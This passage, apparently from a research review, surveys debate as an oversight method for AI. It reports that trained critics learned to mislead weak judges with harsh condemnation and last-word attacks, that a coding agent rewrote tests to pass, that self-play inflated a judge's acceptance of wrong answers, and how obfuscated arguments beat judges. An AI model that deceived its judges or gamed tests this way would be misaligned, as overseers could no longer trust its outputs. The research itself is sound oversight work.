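Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The prompt stated the limit, and critiques that exceeded it received a penalty proportional to the excess. The original solution and both players' private reasoning had no word limit. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues did not test longer limits in the main experiment.

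The researchers conclude that judge hacking is "probably the default result from training with debate" unless the designers restrict the players. This seriously qualifies the headline result, which came from a particular balance between the two players. Adding an opponent was not enough to protect the judge, and without restrictions the opponent also had a reason to exploit the judge.

The order of play gives the critic an advantage. It sees the finished solution and can look for the most effective attack, whereas the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Kenton and colleagues point out that this could be good, because only an overwhelmingly convincing solution would survive. But the critiques they read often demanded that the judge reject the solution for a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", in capitals and bold type. They see this as judge hacking and admit that it does not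 inspire confidence.

A word limit weakens good critiques along with bad ones. A hundred words were enough to show that one sum could not reach its supposed minimum, but they may be too few to explain an error that depends on several earlier steps, especially to a judge that needs the background spelled out. The judge may then accept the wrong answer and reward the proposer for it. Debate may therefore work less well on the mistakes that a weak judge most needs help with.

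Restrictions on form can also backfire. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models to answer questions from retrieved documents. A formatting penalty, a common remedy for gaming the reward, raised the rate of verbatim copying from 27% to 99%.

A developer also has no clear way to choose a limit for a task without an answer key. Win rates can be measured without a key, so a critic that wins almost every debate is an obvious warning sign, but milder exploitation would be harder to detect. If the critic wins 40% of debates, the developer can't tell from that number whether 40% of the solutions are wrong or the critic is also defeating many correct ones. Kenton and colleagues could check their limits against known answers. They hope to find rules, or stronger judges, that allow longer critiques without the same vulnerability.

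### Extra cost and checkable answers

Debate training also uses more computation, because it takes more steps to reach its peak and requires the model to write critiques and the judge to read them. Kenton and colleagues add that the code is more complex and the training harder to get right. They do not report the total computation, so it is hard to say how much of the two-point gain a developer could have obtained by using the same amount of computation on something else, such as more votes from the judge.

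The proposer was only modestly more capable than the judge. At its peak with a critic, it solved about 75% of held-out problems, eight percentage points more than the judge alone. The two models also come from the same family and probably learned from similar data. A person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways, although the experiment is a closer match if developers use each generation of models to supervise the next.

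Mathematics made the experiment measurable, but it is an unusual setting for debate. The judge must decide whether the final answer is correct, and a solution with a bad step can still reach the right number. Even after the critic finds a real flaw, the judge may have to solve the whole problem itself. That removes some of the advantage debate has in theory, which is that exposing one false step settles the matter. The judge is also instructed to call a solution incorrect if it uses an advanced theorem without proving it. The researchers score the verdict only by the final answer, so a judge that follows its instructions can be marked wrong.

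Methods like this are most needed for tasks with no clear right answer. Kenton and colleagues give the examples of code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain, and a programming agent that changes the tests so that its code will pass. They fear that a model rewarded often enough for such behaviour may learn more generally that the ends justify the means, and they see preventing this as the main reason to make rewards more accurate. But persuasion may work better when there is no calculation to check, and flattery or a plausible argument may be harder for the judge to tell from a good answer. For such tasks, they propose training with a small model and a small judge, then using a much stronger model that took no part in the training in place of an answer key.

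## When does training to win teach debaters to mislead the judge?

Training to win teaches a debater to mislead the judge when that is the easiest way left to earn reward. Critics are especially likely to learn this because they gain nothing by agreeing with a correct solution. Once the proposer makes few mistakes, or mistakes too subtle for the critic to find, the critic can only gain by making the judge doubt good work. Wells and others (2026) saw this happen when they trained debaters on competition mathematics. The proposer's answers kept improving while the judge became much worse at recognising correct ones.

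### Better answers and worse verdicts

Wells and others trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open-weight model, to play both proposer and critic. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a public collection of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in some runs and a frozen copy of the Qwen model in others.

They tried two forms of debate. In the two-turn form, the proposer presents a solution and the critic attacks it. The four-turn form adds a reply from the proposer and a closing speech from the critic. For comparison, they trained one proposer that argued to the judge without a critic, a setup they call consultancy, and another that earned reward only when its answer matched the answer key. They expected the proposer to be least accurate under consultancy and most accurate when trained with the answer key.

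Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both forms of debate scored between the floor and the ceiling. With the Qwen judge, the four methods gave similar results. That judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could help it only a little.

Meanwhile, in the four-turn run with the Llama judge, judge accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge showed the same pattern, but more slowly and to a lesser degree. The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, typically for falling short of a complete proof, whether or not it contained an error. In four-turn debates, the critic often agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the closing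 speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

These results come from a single random seed, though Wells and others say that their other runs looked similar. They also spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, so debate's lead over the floor may partly reflect better prompts. Without a run against a frozen critic, they can't say how much difference training the critic made. The evidence for the judge's decline is stronger than the evidence for debate's lead, because the decline appeared with both judges and the transcripts contain an obvious cause.

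### Why the answers could still improve

A proposer can still learn from a judge that rejects most of its correct solutions, like the very harsh judge in the earlier example. Wells and others had the model debate each problem eight times and compared the proposer's eight rewards with one another, so training could reinforce a solution that did better than the other attempts even when nearly all of them lost.

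Suppose the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones (invented figures). If 80% of the solutions are correct, this judge is right only 35% of the time. But a correct solution is still four times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training favours correct answers.

There is a practical limit, because the proposer learns nothing from a group of eight solutions that all get the same reward. Assume each debate ends in a single yes or no. With the figures above and 80% of solutions correct, a solution wins 17% of the time, so all eight lose in about 23% of groups. If the acceptance rates dropped to 2% for correct solutions and 0.5% for wrong ones, a correct solution would still be four times as likely to win as a wrong one, but all eight would lose in 87% of groups, and most of the computation spent training the proposer would be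 wasted.

Accuracy kept rising in the experiment, which suggests that the judge still favoured correct solutions to some degree. Wells and others think one could accept a misleading critic when only the proposer's answers matter, but they regard the critic's behaviour as perhaps their most important finding.

### Without a critic, the judge errs in the other direction

A judge that accepts almost everything can be worse for training than one that rejects almost everything. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts. The model answered grade-school mathematics problems, judged its answers without seeing the answer key, and then learned by direct preference optimisation to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou calls this self-play, but the model has no opponent, so the set-up is closer to consultancy than to debate.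 Zhou had the model answer in a brief format with its reasoning switched off to make errors more likely.

After two iterations, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The acceptance rates from one of the three runs show how little useful signal was left:

| Judge | Accepts correct answers | Accepts wrong answers | Difference |
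|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's judge, before self-play | 96.4% | 65.1% | 31.3 points |
| Zhou's judge, after self-play | 96.5% | 90.6% | 5.9 points |
| Invented judge facing a harsh critic | 20% | 5% | 15 points |

The invented judge rejects correct answers far more often than Zhou's judge does, yet it gives the proposer a stronger incentive to be right. Critics push a judge towards rejecting correct answers, and unopposed proposers push it towards accepting wrong ones. Either pressure can leave the judge equally likely to accept correct and wrong answers.

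When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers directly, the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated and accuracy rose by about three points, so the problem lay in the judge's verdicts. It was not specific to one judge, since models from three families unanimously accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers. With a Gemma model in place of Qwen, only three of five runs showed the same inflation, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

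Zhou found that the judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging. It accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason. On programming problems, the same method made the smallest judge less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Writing an answer first therefore helps least on problems the judge can't solve, which are the ones where debate is most needed.

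### Why two similar experiments ended differently

Kenton and colleagues also trained one model as proposer and critic on mathematics, but their standard judge stayed reliable. The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Wells and others | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Largely solved by the model before training | About a third unsolved before training |
| Private reasoning | At most 768 tokens | No word limit |
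| Critiques | At most 768 tokens | 50, 100 or 150 words |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic, or proposer where there is a rebuttal |
| Judge's verdicts | Worsened in the four-turn runs | Stayed stable with the standard judge |
| Proposer's answers | Improved | Improved, then held steady |

Wells and others blame the rules of the game. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, and it speaks last. Both rules also applied in the main runs by Kenton and colleagues, where the judge reads the solution and one critique. Late in training, those critics also rarely conceded, but the judge stayed accurate. So the rules may make a critic dishonest without making the judge inaccurate. Speaking last could still matter when the judge is weak, since the weakened judge in the Gemini experiment did better when the proposer spoke last.

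Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model had little left to learn on these problems. They suspect that Wells and others shortened its reasoning to create room for improvement. A nearly solved task is also bad for training critics. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only by exposing real errors can win at most 5% of its debates, compared with 30% if 70% are correct. To win more often, it has to convince the judge that correct solutions are wrong.

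Short reasoning could have made this worse. A critic that has no room to work through a problem will often fail to find the faulty step, but it can still confidently condemn a solution in a few words. *When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends checking two things before using debate to produce rewards, namely whether the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and whether the judge responds to a critique by checking the solution or simply believes it. The Llama judge seems to have ended up believing the critic.

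The evidence is strongest for the length of the critiques, because Kenton and colleagues varied it within their experiment. When their critic could write as much as it liked, it came to dominate, so hard problems and unrestricted private reasoning were not enough to protect the judge. The critics trained by Wells and others could write up to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words, several times the longest limit in the Gemini experiment.

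This explanation doesn't easily account for why the proposer's accuracy collapsed when critics had no limit, according to the Kenton and colleagues blog post, but kept rising in the Qwen experiment. The 768-token cap may have stopped the critic from winning everything, or a longer run might also have ended in collapse.

Two details of the set-ups may also have contributed. Wells and others asked the judge to assess the quality of a solution but scored its verdicts by the final answer. A judge who agreed with a valid objection that a solution wasn't a full proof would therefore be marked wrong if the final answer was correct. Wells and others also compared critiques of eight different solutions to the same problem, so a critic could earn a high relative reward just by being assigned a wrong solution. Kenton and colleagues compared several critiques of the same solution, which removes that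 source of luck.

To separate the explanations, researchers would need to change one thing at a time while keeping the model, judge and training algorithm the same. The most informative run would repeat the four-turn Qwen debate with critiques limited to 100 words. If the judge then kept accepting correct solutions, length was probably the main cause. If not, researchers could try harder problems with the same short reasoning, and then longer reasoning on those harder problems, since longer reasoning on the original problems would leave almost nothing to learn. A further run could have both players write their closing speeches at the same time, which Wells and others suggest so that the critic no longer has the last word. They also suggest penalising critics when the proposer can show that an objection is unfounded.

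Testing every combination of word limit, difficulty, reasoning length and speaking order would take 16 set-ups, or 48 runs with three seeds each. Wells and others estimate that 100 training steps cost about $250, so the experiment would cost at least $12,000, and longer reasoning would add to that. For each run, researchers should report how often the judge accepts correct solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones, because overall judge accuracy combines the two.

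### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A proposer can usually answer an unfounded objection if it is allowed to reply, because it knows why the objection is wrong. An obfuscated argument is harder to answer, because the honest debater can't tell which step is wrong even though it knows the conclusion is false. A longer debate or a right of reply may therefore not help.

Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running human debates, many of them about physics. They had already found remedies for several simpler tricks, but they found none for obfuscated arguments. When a debater exploited an ambiguous statement, for instance, the opponent could question a copy of that debater from the moment of the statement. The copy didn't know how the debate had gone since, so it couldn't pick whichever meaning had become convenient.

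RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, illustrates the problem. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without finding either factor, but finding one is far beyond any known method. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It splits the possible factors into two ranges and asserts separately that each range contains no factor. At least one assertion must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. It has to guess which one to challenge, and the dishonest debater then splits that range again. If each guess has an even chance of being right, the honest debater has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still be challenging a false assertion after ten rounds. Otherwise, the judge checks a true assertion and sides with the dishonest debater.

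This problem doesn't arise in the 2018 proposal's prime-counting game, where Bob can always find the false half because the debaters have unlimited computing power, which trained models lack.

The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about an honest proof, saying that one of the steps must be wrong but that it doesn't know which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is sound and the other insists is flawed somewhere. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

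A judge that requires critics to identify a definite error will therefore accept obfuscated arguments, but one that lets critics win by raising general doubts will reject correct solutions, as the Llama judge did.

Barnes and Christiano concede that the example with primes is too easy to spot, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof of a primality test. The physics arguments worried them more, because they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and nothing in the early branches showed which half contained the mistake. Honest arguments were nearly as unwieldy. Two of them had reached around 30 statements each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to favour the honest side.

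Experts run into this problem because they often know an answer through experience and intuition rather than through the steps they would need to show a layperson. A physicist may be certain that an iceberg won't behave as claimed but unable to find the bad step in someone else's 50-step derivation. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a debate can only establish an argument if checking its steps at random would probably expose any flaw. Such an argument has to be short, or has to stay valid unless many of its steps are wrong.

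### Letting the opponent answer with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's role. The prover, Alice, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Her opponent, Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down. A person judges the last claim.

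Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each claim then has a 90% probability of being true, but the conclusion, which needs all ten, has a probability of zero. Alice now has to find a mistake in these numbers. If she picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. If the judge checks that claim at once, her average gain is

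0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Bob has defeated the argument without finding its flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare him to a code reviewer who can't locate a bug but can say where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

An honest Alice needs protection from this tactic, because Bob could cast the same doubt on a correct argument. The protocol protects her only if her argument is stable. This means that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fairly small number.

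Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. For the argument that needs all ten claims, ρ is 10, and for a proof with 1,000 indispensable steps, 1,000.

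An honest prover who has only a fragile argument may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a dishonest one, and they argue that people should distrust arguments that rest on many uncertain judgements all being exactly right. But much of mathematics and engineering rests on long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, and the protocol deals with obfuscation partly by not guaranteeing that an honest prover will win in these cases.

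The guarantee also requires the honest prover to be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up. The proven limit on Bob's computation includes the factor 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of claims at each step. For ten claims that is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few at a time. Three researchers who joined the project after an earlier preprint found and fixed an error in its main theorem. The corrected version, from July 2026, defines stability using the probability of each claim taken separately, instead of conditional probabilities, where the probability of one claim depends on the others.

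*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the game for the same class of problems. Bob no longer gives probabilities. He can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or pick one of her claims at random and continue the debate on that claim.

In one example, Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, when a majority do not. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, so checking one at random from those she counts as support exposes her at least a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single false one could overturn her majority, and Bob can object that the argument is too fragile.

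The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of the argument. With ρ equal to 4 and five levels, it is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 repetitions would give Bob a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. Exploring the whole argument would instead mean checking about 9.5 billion claims if there were 99 at each step.

This protocol also gives each player a strategy that works against any opponent. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, so he may have to learn a new one whenever she changes hers. Li and colleagues expect their version to be easier to train. They also prove that, for arguments of a given fragility, no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. This result supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion from human debates that random checking must be able to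 find the flaw.

### The trained version

Guan and Hou trained a prover and an estimator on QuALITY questions, and neither learned to play the game well. They measured the estimator's performance with the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. Lower is better, and an estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score fluctuated during training but didn't steadily improve, and the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%. In a published debate from a model with three billion parameters, the estimator's guesses were close to 50% at every level, although it had access to the whole story. The prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

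These measurements better support the view that the prover failed to learn than Guan and Hou's account, in which it exploited the estimator's weaknesses. The prover's distance from its starting model stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. Since it hardly changed, it can't have learned much about misleading anyone. Runs with three and eight billion parameters had similar trouble, although the largest completed only 120 iterations in four days.

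Guan and Hou don't think the result refutes the theory, which assumes a well-calibrated estimator and sensible smaller claims. Their debates were also shallow, with no arguments designed to hide a flaw and no measurement of obfuscation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether prover-estimator debate would stop a capable model from using obfuscated arguments, or whether training would teach a model to use them.

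## Do the findings hold for human judges, other tasks and weaker judges?

Nobody yet knows whether the training results hold for human judges, a wider range of tasks or much weaker judges. Nearly all the evidence on these points comes from models that researchers prompted to argue but did not train to debate. This evidence shows how well a judge can use a debate between such models, but training may change how debaters try to win.

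### People as judges

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up.

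In the main debate experiment, each participant picked a statement, read one debate about it and picked again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of at most 100 words. Participants were not allowed to look anything up, and the debaters had no source text to quote. In the debate on supersonic flight, one debater pointed to Concorde's commercial service and the other denied that reliable supersonic airliners had existed, so participants had to decide which debater to believe.

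Two further groups also read a debate and answered alone, before going on to a discussion. Their answers at that point measure the same thing as the main experiment:

| What the judges read | People | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Debate, main experiment | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
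| Debate, before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 13.3% | 17.1% |

Carro and colleagues emphasise the 16-point gain in the main experiment (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). The other two gains were smaller and not significant on their own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, as 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Debate therefore probably helped, but ten points is a better estimate of the gain than sixteen. The main group started unusually low, which left it more room to improve.

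Consultancy changed more minds, but about as often for the worse as for the better. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making people more accurate. The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is less certain, because the main debate group was only nine points ahead, about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference.

An accuracy of 59% is also far below the 88% that human judges reached in the QuALITY debates of Khan and others, where they could rely on verified quotations. The false side in the new experiment may even have been easier to catch than a debater trained to win, because the researchers told it to stay consistent with a false view of the whole topic. A trained debater might have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about American policy.

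In a further experiment, participants read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about another statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as in the main experiment. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of reading a debate carries over to related questions, but the result is also compatible with guessing, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%.

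### Several human judges together

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from 216 participants who had read debates, and took each group's majority vote. Groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges got more weight, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The researchers formed the groups after collecting the answers, so these results reuse the same judgements and provide no separate evidence that debate works.

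The benefit of voting is mostly arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 65% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only 43% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if the debate leaves each judge more likely to be right than wrong. If a trick fooled most people, voting would make the wrong answer even more likely to win.

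Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. Small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading the debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. People who discussed the question with two language models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Confidence was more useful. Across answers from the debate and discussion experiments, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. A developer could keep only the confident verdicts, but would lose the rest. Consultancy had also raised confidence without raising accuracy, so this filter might fail against a debater that has learned to make people feel sure.

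### Model judges on the same questions

The same debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of language-model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models hardly changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 was still 20 points more accurate than people after the debate had lowered its accuracy. The title *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* therefore describes whether judges improved, not which judges were more accurate. Carro and colleagues think that the models had already learned many of the facts in training, so the debates added little.

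The researchers also told some model judges to hold a false belief about the topic, to imitate people who start out wrong. These judges rarely recovered. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the researchers instructed the judges to answer from their assigned perspective, and also to revise it if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

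### No known human test of trained debaters

None of these debaters had trained by self-play, and no published experiment seems to have used human judges for debaters trained that way. Arnesen and colleagues used language models as judges, as did the two mathematics experiments of 2026. The review of debate training by Carro and colleagues mentions no human judges either, though it may have missed a test. The closest to such a test is Radhakrishnan's informal blind reading of debates in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*.

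Results with model judges could overstate or understate how easily debaters would mislead people. A person would probably notice a solution that includes an imaginary review by the judge, which fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. But a person may be easier to mislead with a confident false claim about a subject they don't know. Carro and colleagues did not tell the debaters what each participant believed, but a debater trained on human verdicts could learn which beliefs are common and build its case on them.

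Training on human verdicts would be expensive. In each of their two rounds of self-play, Arnesen and colleagues used about 20 times as many judged debates as Carro and colleagues had participants. Testing already trained debaters with human judges would be much cheaper. A few hundred people could judge debates from before and after self-play, enough to show whether a large change in accuracy carries over to human judges. Detecting a change of only four points, like the one Arnesen and colleagues found, would take several thousand verdicts.

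### When the judge sees everything

When the judge can see the whole problem, debate only sometimes helps. Elasky and colleagues tried to find out what determines whether it helps, using 976 competitive programming problems and 120 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, with no training. The proposer wrote its own solution, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution and no critic replied.

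They measured the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. The F1 score for one kind of answer is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The earlier judge saw 70 correct and 30 wrong solutions, accepted 63 of the correct ones and rejected 18 of the wrong ones. Its F1 is 126/145, or 0.87, for correct solutions and 36/55, or 0.65, for wrong ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.76. A judge that accepted all 100 solutions would be 70% accurate, but its F1 for wrong solutions would be zero and its macro-F1 only 0.41.

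| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

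Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. But the gain for the larger Qwen pair depends on the prompt, which originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before deciding. Without these instructions, the consultancy score rose to 0.774, the debate score barely changed, and the gain halved to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower estimate more reliable.

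With the larger Qwen pair, the critic helped mainly by exposing faulty programs. Adding only the critic's opening statement to the solution made the judge 35 points less likely to accept a wrong program and hardly changed how often it accepted correct ones. Opus 4.5, as judge, tended instead to reject correct puzzle solutions, and the critic's opening statement made it 33 points more likely to accept them.

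A commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' post about the study, objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to judges whose verdicts are evenly balanced, even if they guess. Elasky and Nakasako calculated that random judges with the same acceptance rates would have given debate an advantage of about one point for the larger Qwen pair, compared with the 14 they observed. Ordinary accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pair and about 11 for each of the two puzzle pairs, so the gains aren't just a product of macro-F1, though their size depends on the measure used.

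### A critic worth hearing and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues attribute the different results across pairings to two conditions. The critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone, and the judge must check the critic's objections rather than simply accept them.

The first condition is stricter than it sounds. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, even in the two pairings where debate failed. But in those pairings the critic was no better at checking than the judge, so it had nothing to add.

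To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges did so at least 88% of the time in consultancy and at least 91% in debate. With gpt-oss, the rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and with the smaller Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%. When a critic was present, the judges in these two pairings more often summarised the two sides instead of checking the solution.

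The evidence for this explanation comes from only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition alone would have been enough.

A later analysis in the same post raises doubts about how much the judges were checking. The judge of the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because problems that fool the critic are also harder for the judge. But Elasky and Nakasako conclude that the judge was likely "just rubber stamping", although they had told it to verify solutions for itself. Reviewers of the transcripts could easily have missed this, since they read only those with correct verdicts.

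A judge can copy a good critic without harm as long as the critic is honest. The critic in this study was free to agree with a correct solution and got no reward for winning. The critics that Kenton et al. and Wells et al. trained got no reward for agreeing and almost stopped doing so, so a judge that followed them would have rejected correct solutions too. The gains in this study therefore show what a competent, cooperative critic can add, and can't be used to predict the effect of a critic trained to win.

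Elasky and Nakasako later added mathematics. Debate beat consultancy for two of three pairings, including gpt-oss, which had shown no gain on code. But consultancy turns out to be a poor baseline here, because a proposer's defence of its own work can make the judge worse:

| Debater and judge, mathematics | Solution alone | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
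| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

With gpt-oss, the proposer's speeches made the judge less accurate, and debate only restored its accuracy to what it would have been if it had read the solution alone. The critic provided a real benefit, of about five points, only with the larger Qwen pair.

Rebuttals added almost nothing on any task. In the three pairings where debate helped on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. This result agrees with the reading experiments, but it covers only verdicts on finished debates between prompted models. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, however, a rebuttal helped a deliberately weakened judge.

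### Wider gaps between judge and debater

Debate is most useful to a judge that is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. Elasky and colleagues tested a stronger judge by replacing the judge in the larger Qwen pair with the debaters' own model, using the same transcripts. In consultancy, its macro-F1 was 0.805, up from 0.692 for the smaller judge, but in debate it scored 0.837, almost the same as the smaller judge. The gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. It is encouraging that a critic brought the weaker judge roughly to the stronger one's level, but neither judge did much better than the critic's own assessments.

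The smallest judges gained nothing or got worse. Qwen3-4B did no better with debate than with consultancy, and Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, who suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is moderate. Human judges don't fit this pattern neatly, since they knew much less about the topics than Claude Opus 4.5 did and still benefited. They may lack knowledge but be good at noticing when an argument is incoherent, whereas a small model can be weak at both.

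In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and others directly studied the effect of the gap in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. They gave both Elo ratings and compared four games: debate, the party game Mafia, finding hidden backdoors in code, and a war game. They measured success in nested oversight, in which each model in a chain helps to supervise a stronger one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four at a given Elo gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

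The Elo formula gives an idea of how steep such a decline can be. In a contest that followed it exactly, an overseer 200 points behind would win 24% of the time, one 400 points behind 9%, and one 800 points behind 1%. Debate can improve these odds if arguing for the truth is itself an advantage. In the reading experiment by Khan and others, that advantage was worth about 200 points, which would raise the 9% to 24%. Reliable oversight would require a larger advantage or smaller steps between the models. But smaller steps mean a longer chain, along which errors accumulate. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

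These ratings also apply only to the debaters as tested, because debate training could change the advantage of arguing for the correct answer. That advantage grew slightly in the self-play experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, but their judge was stronger than the debaters, so the result doesn't show what would happen with a much weaker judge.

### Letting the models settle the disagreement

If a weak judge can't follow a contest between strong models, it may be better to have the models work out which of them is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method based on human mediation. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then gives its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge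 reads the exchange and answers.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions that exactly one of two models had answered correctly. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the debaters. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its first answer.

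| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
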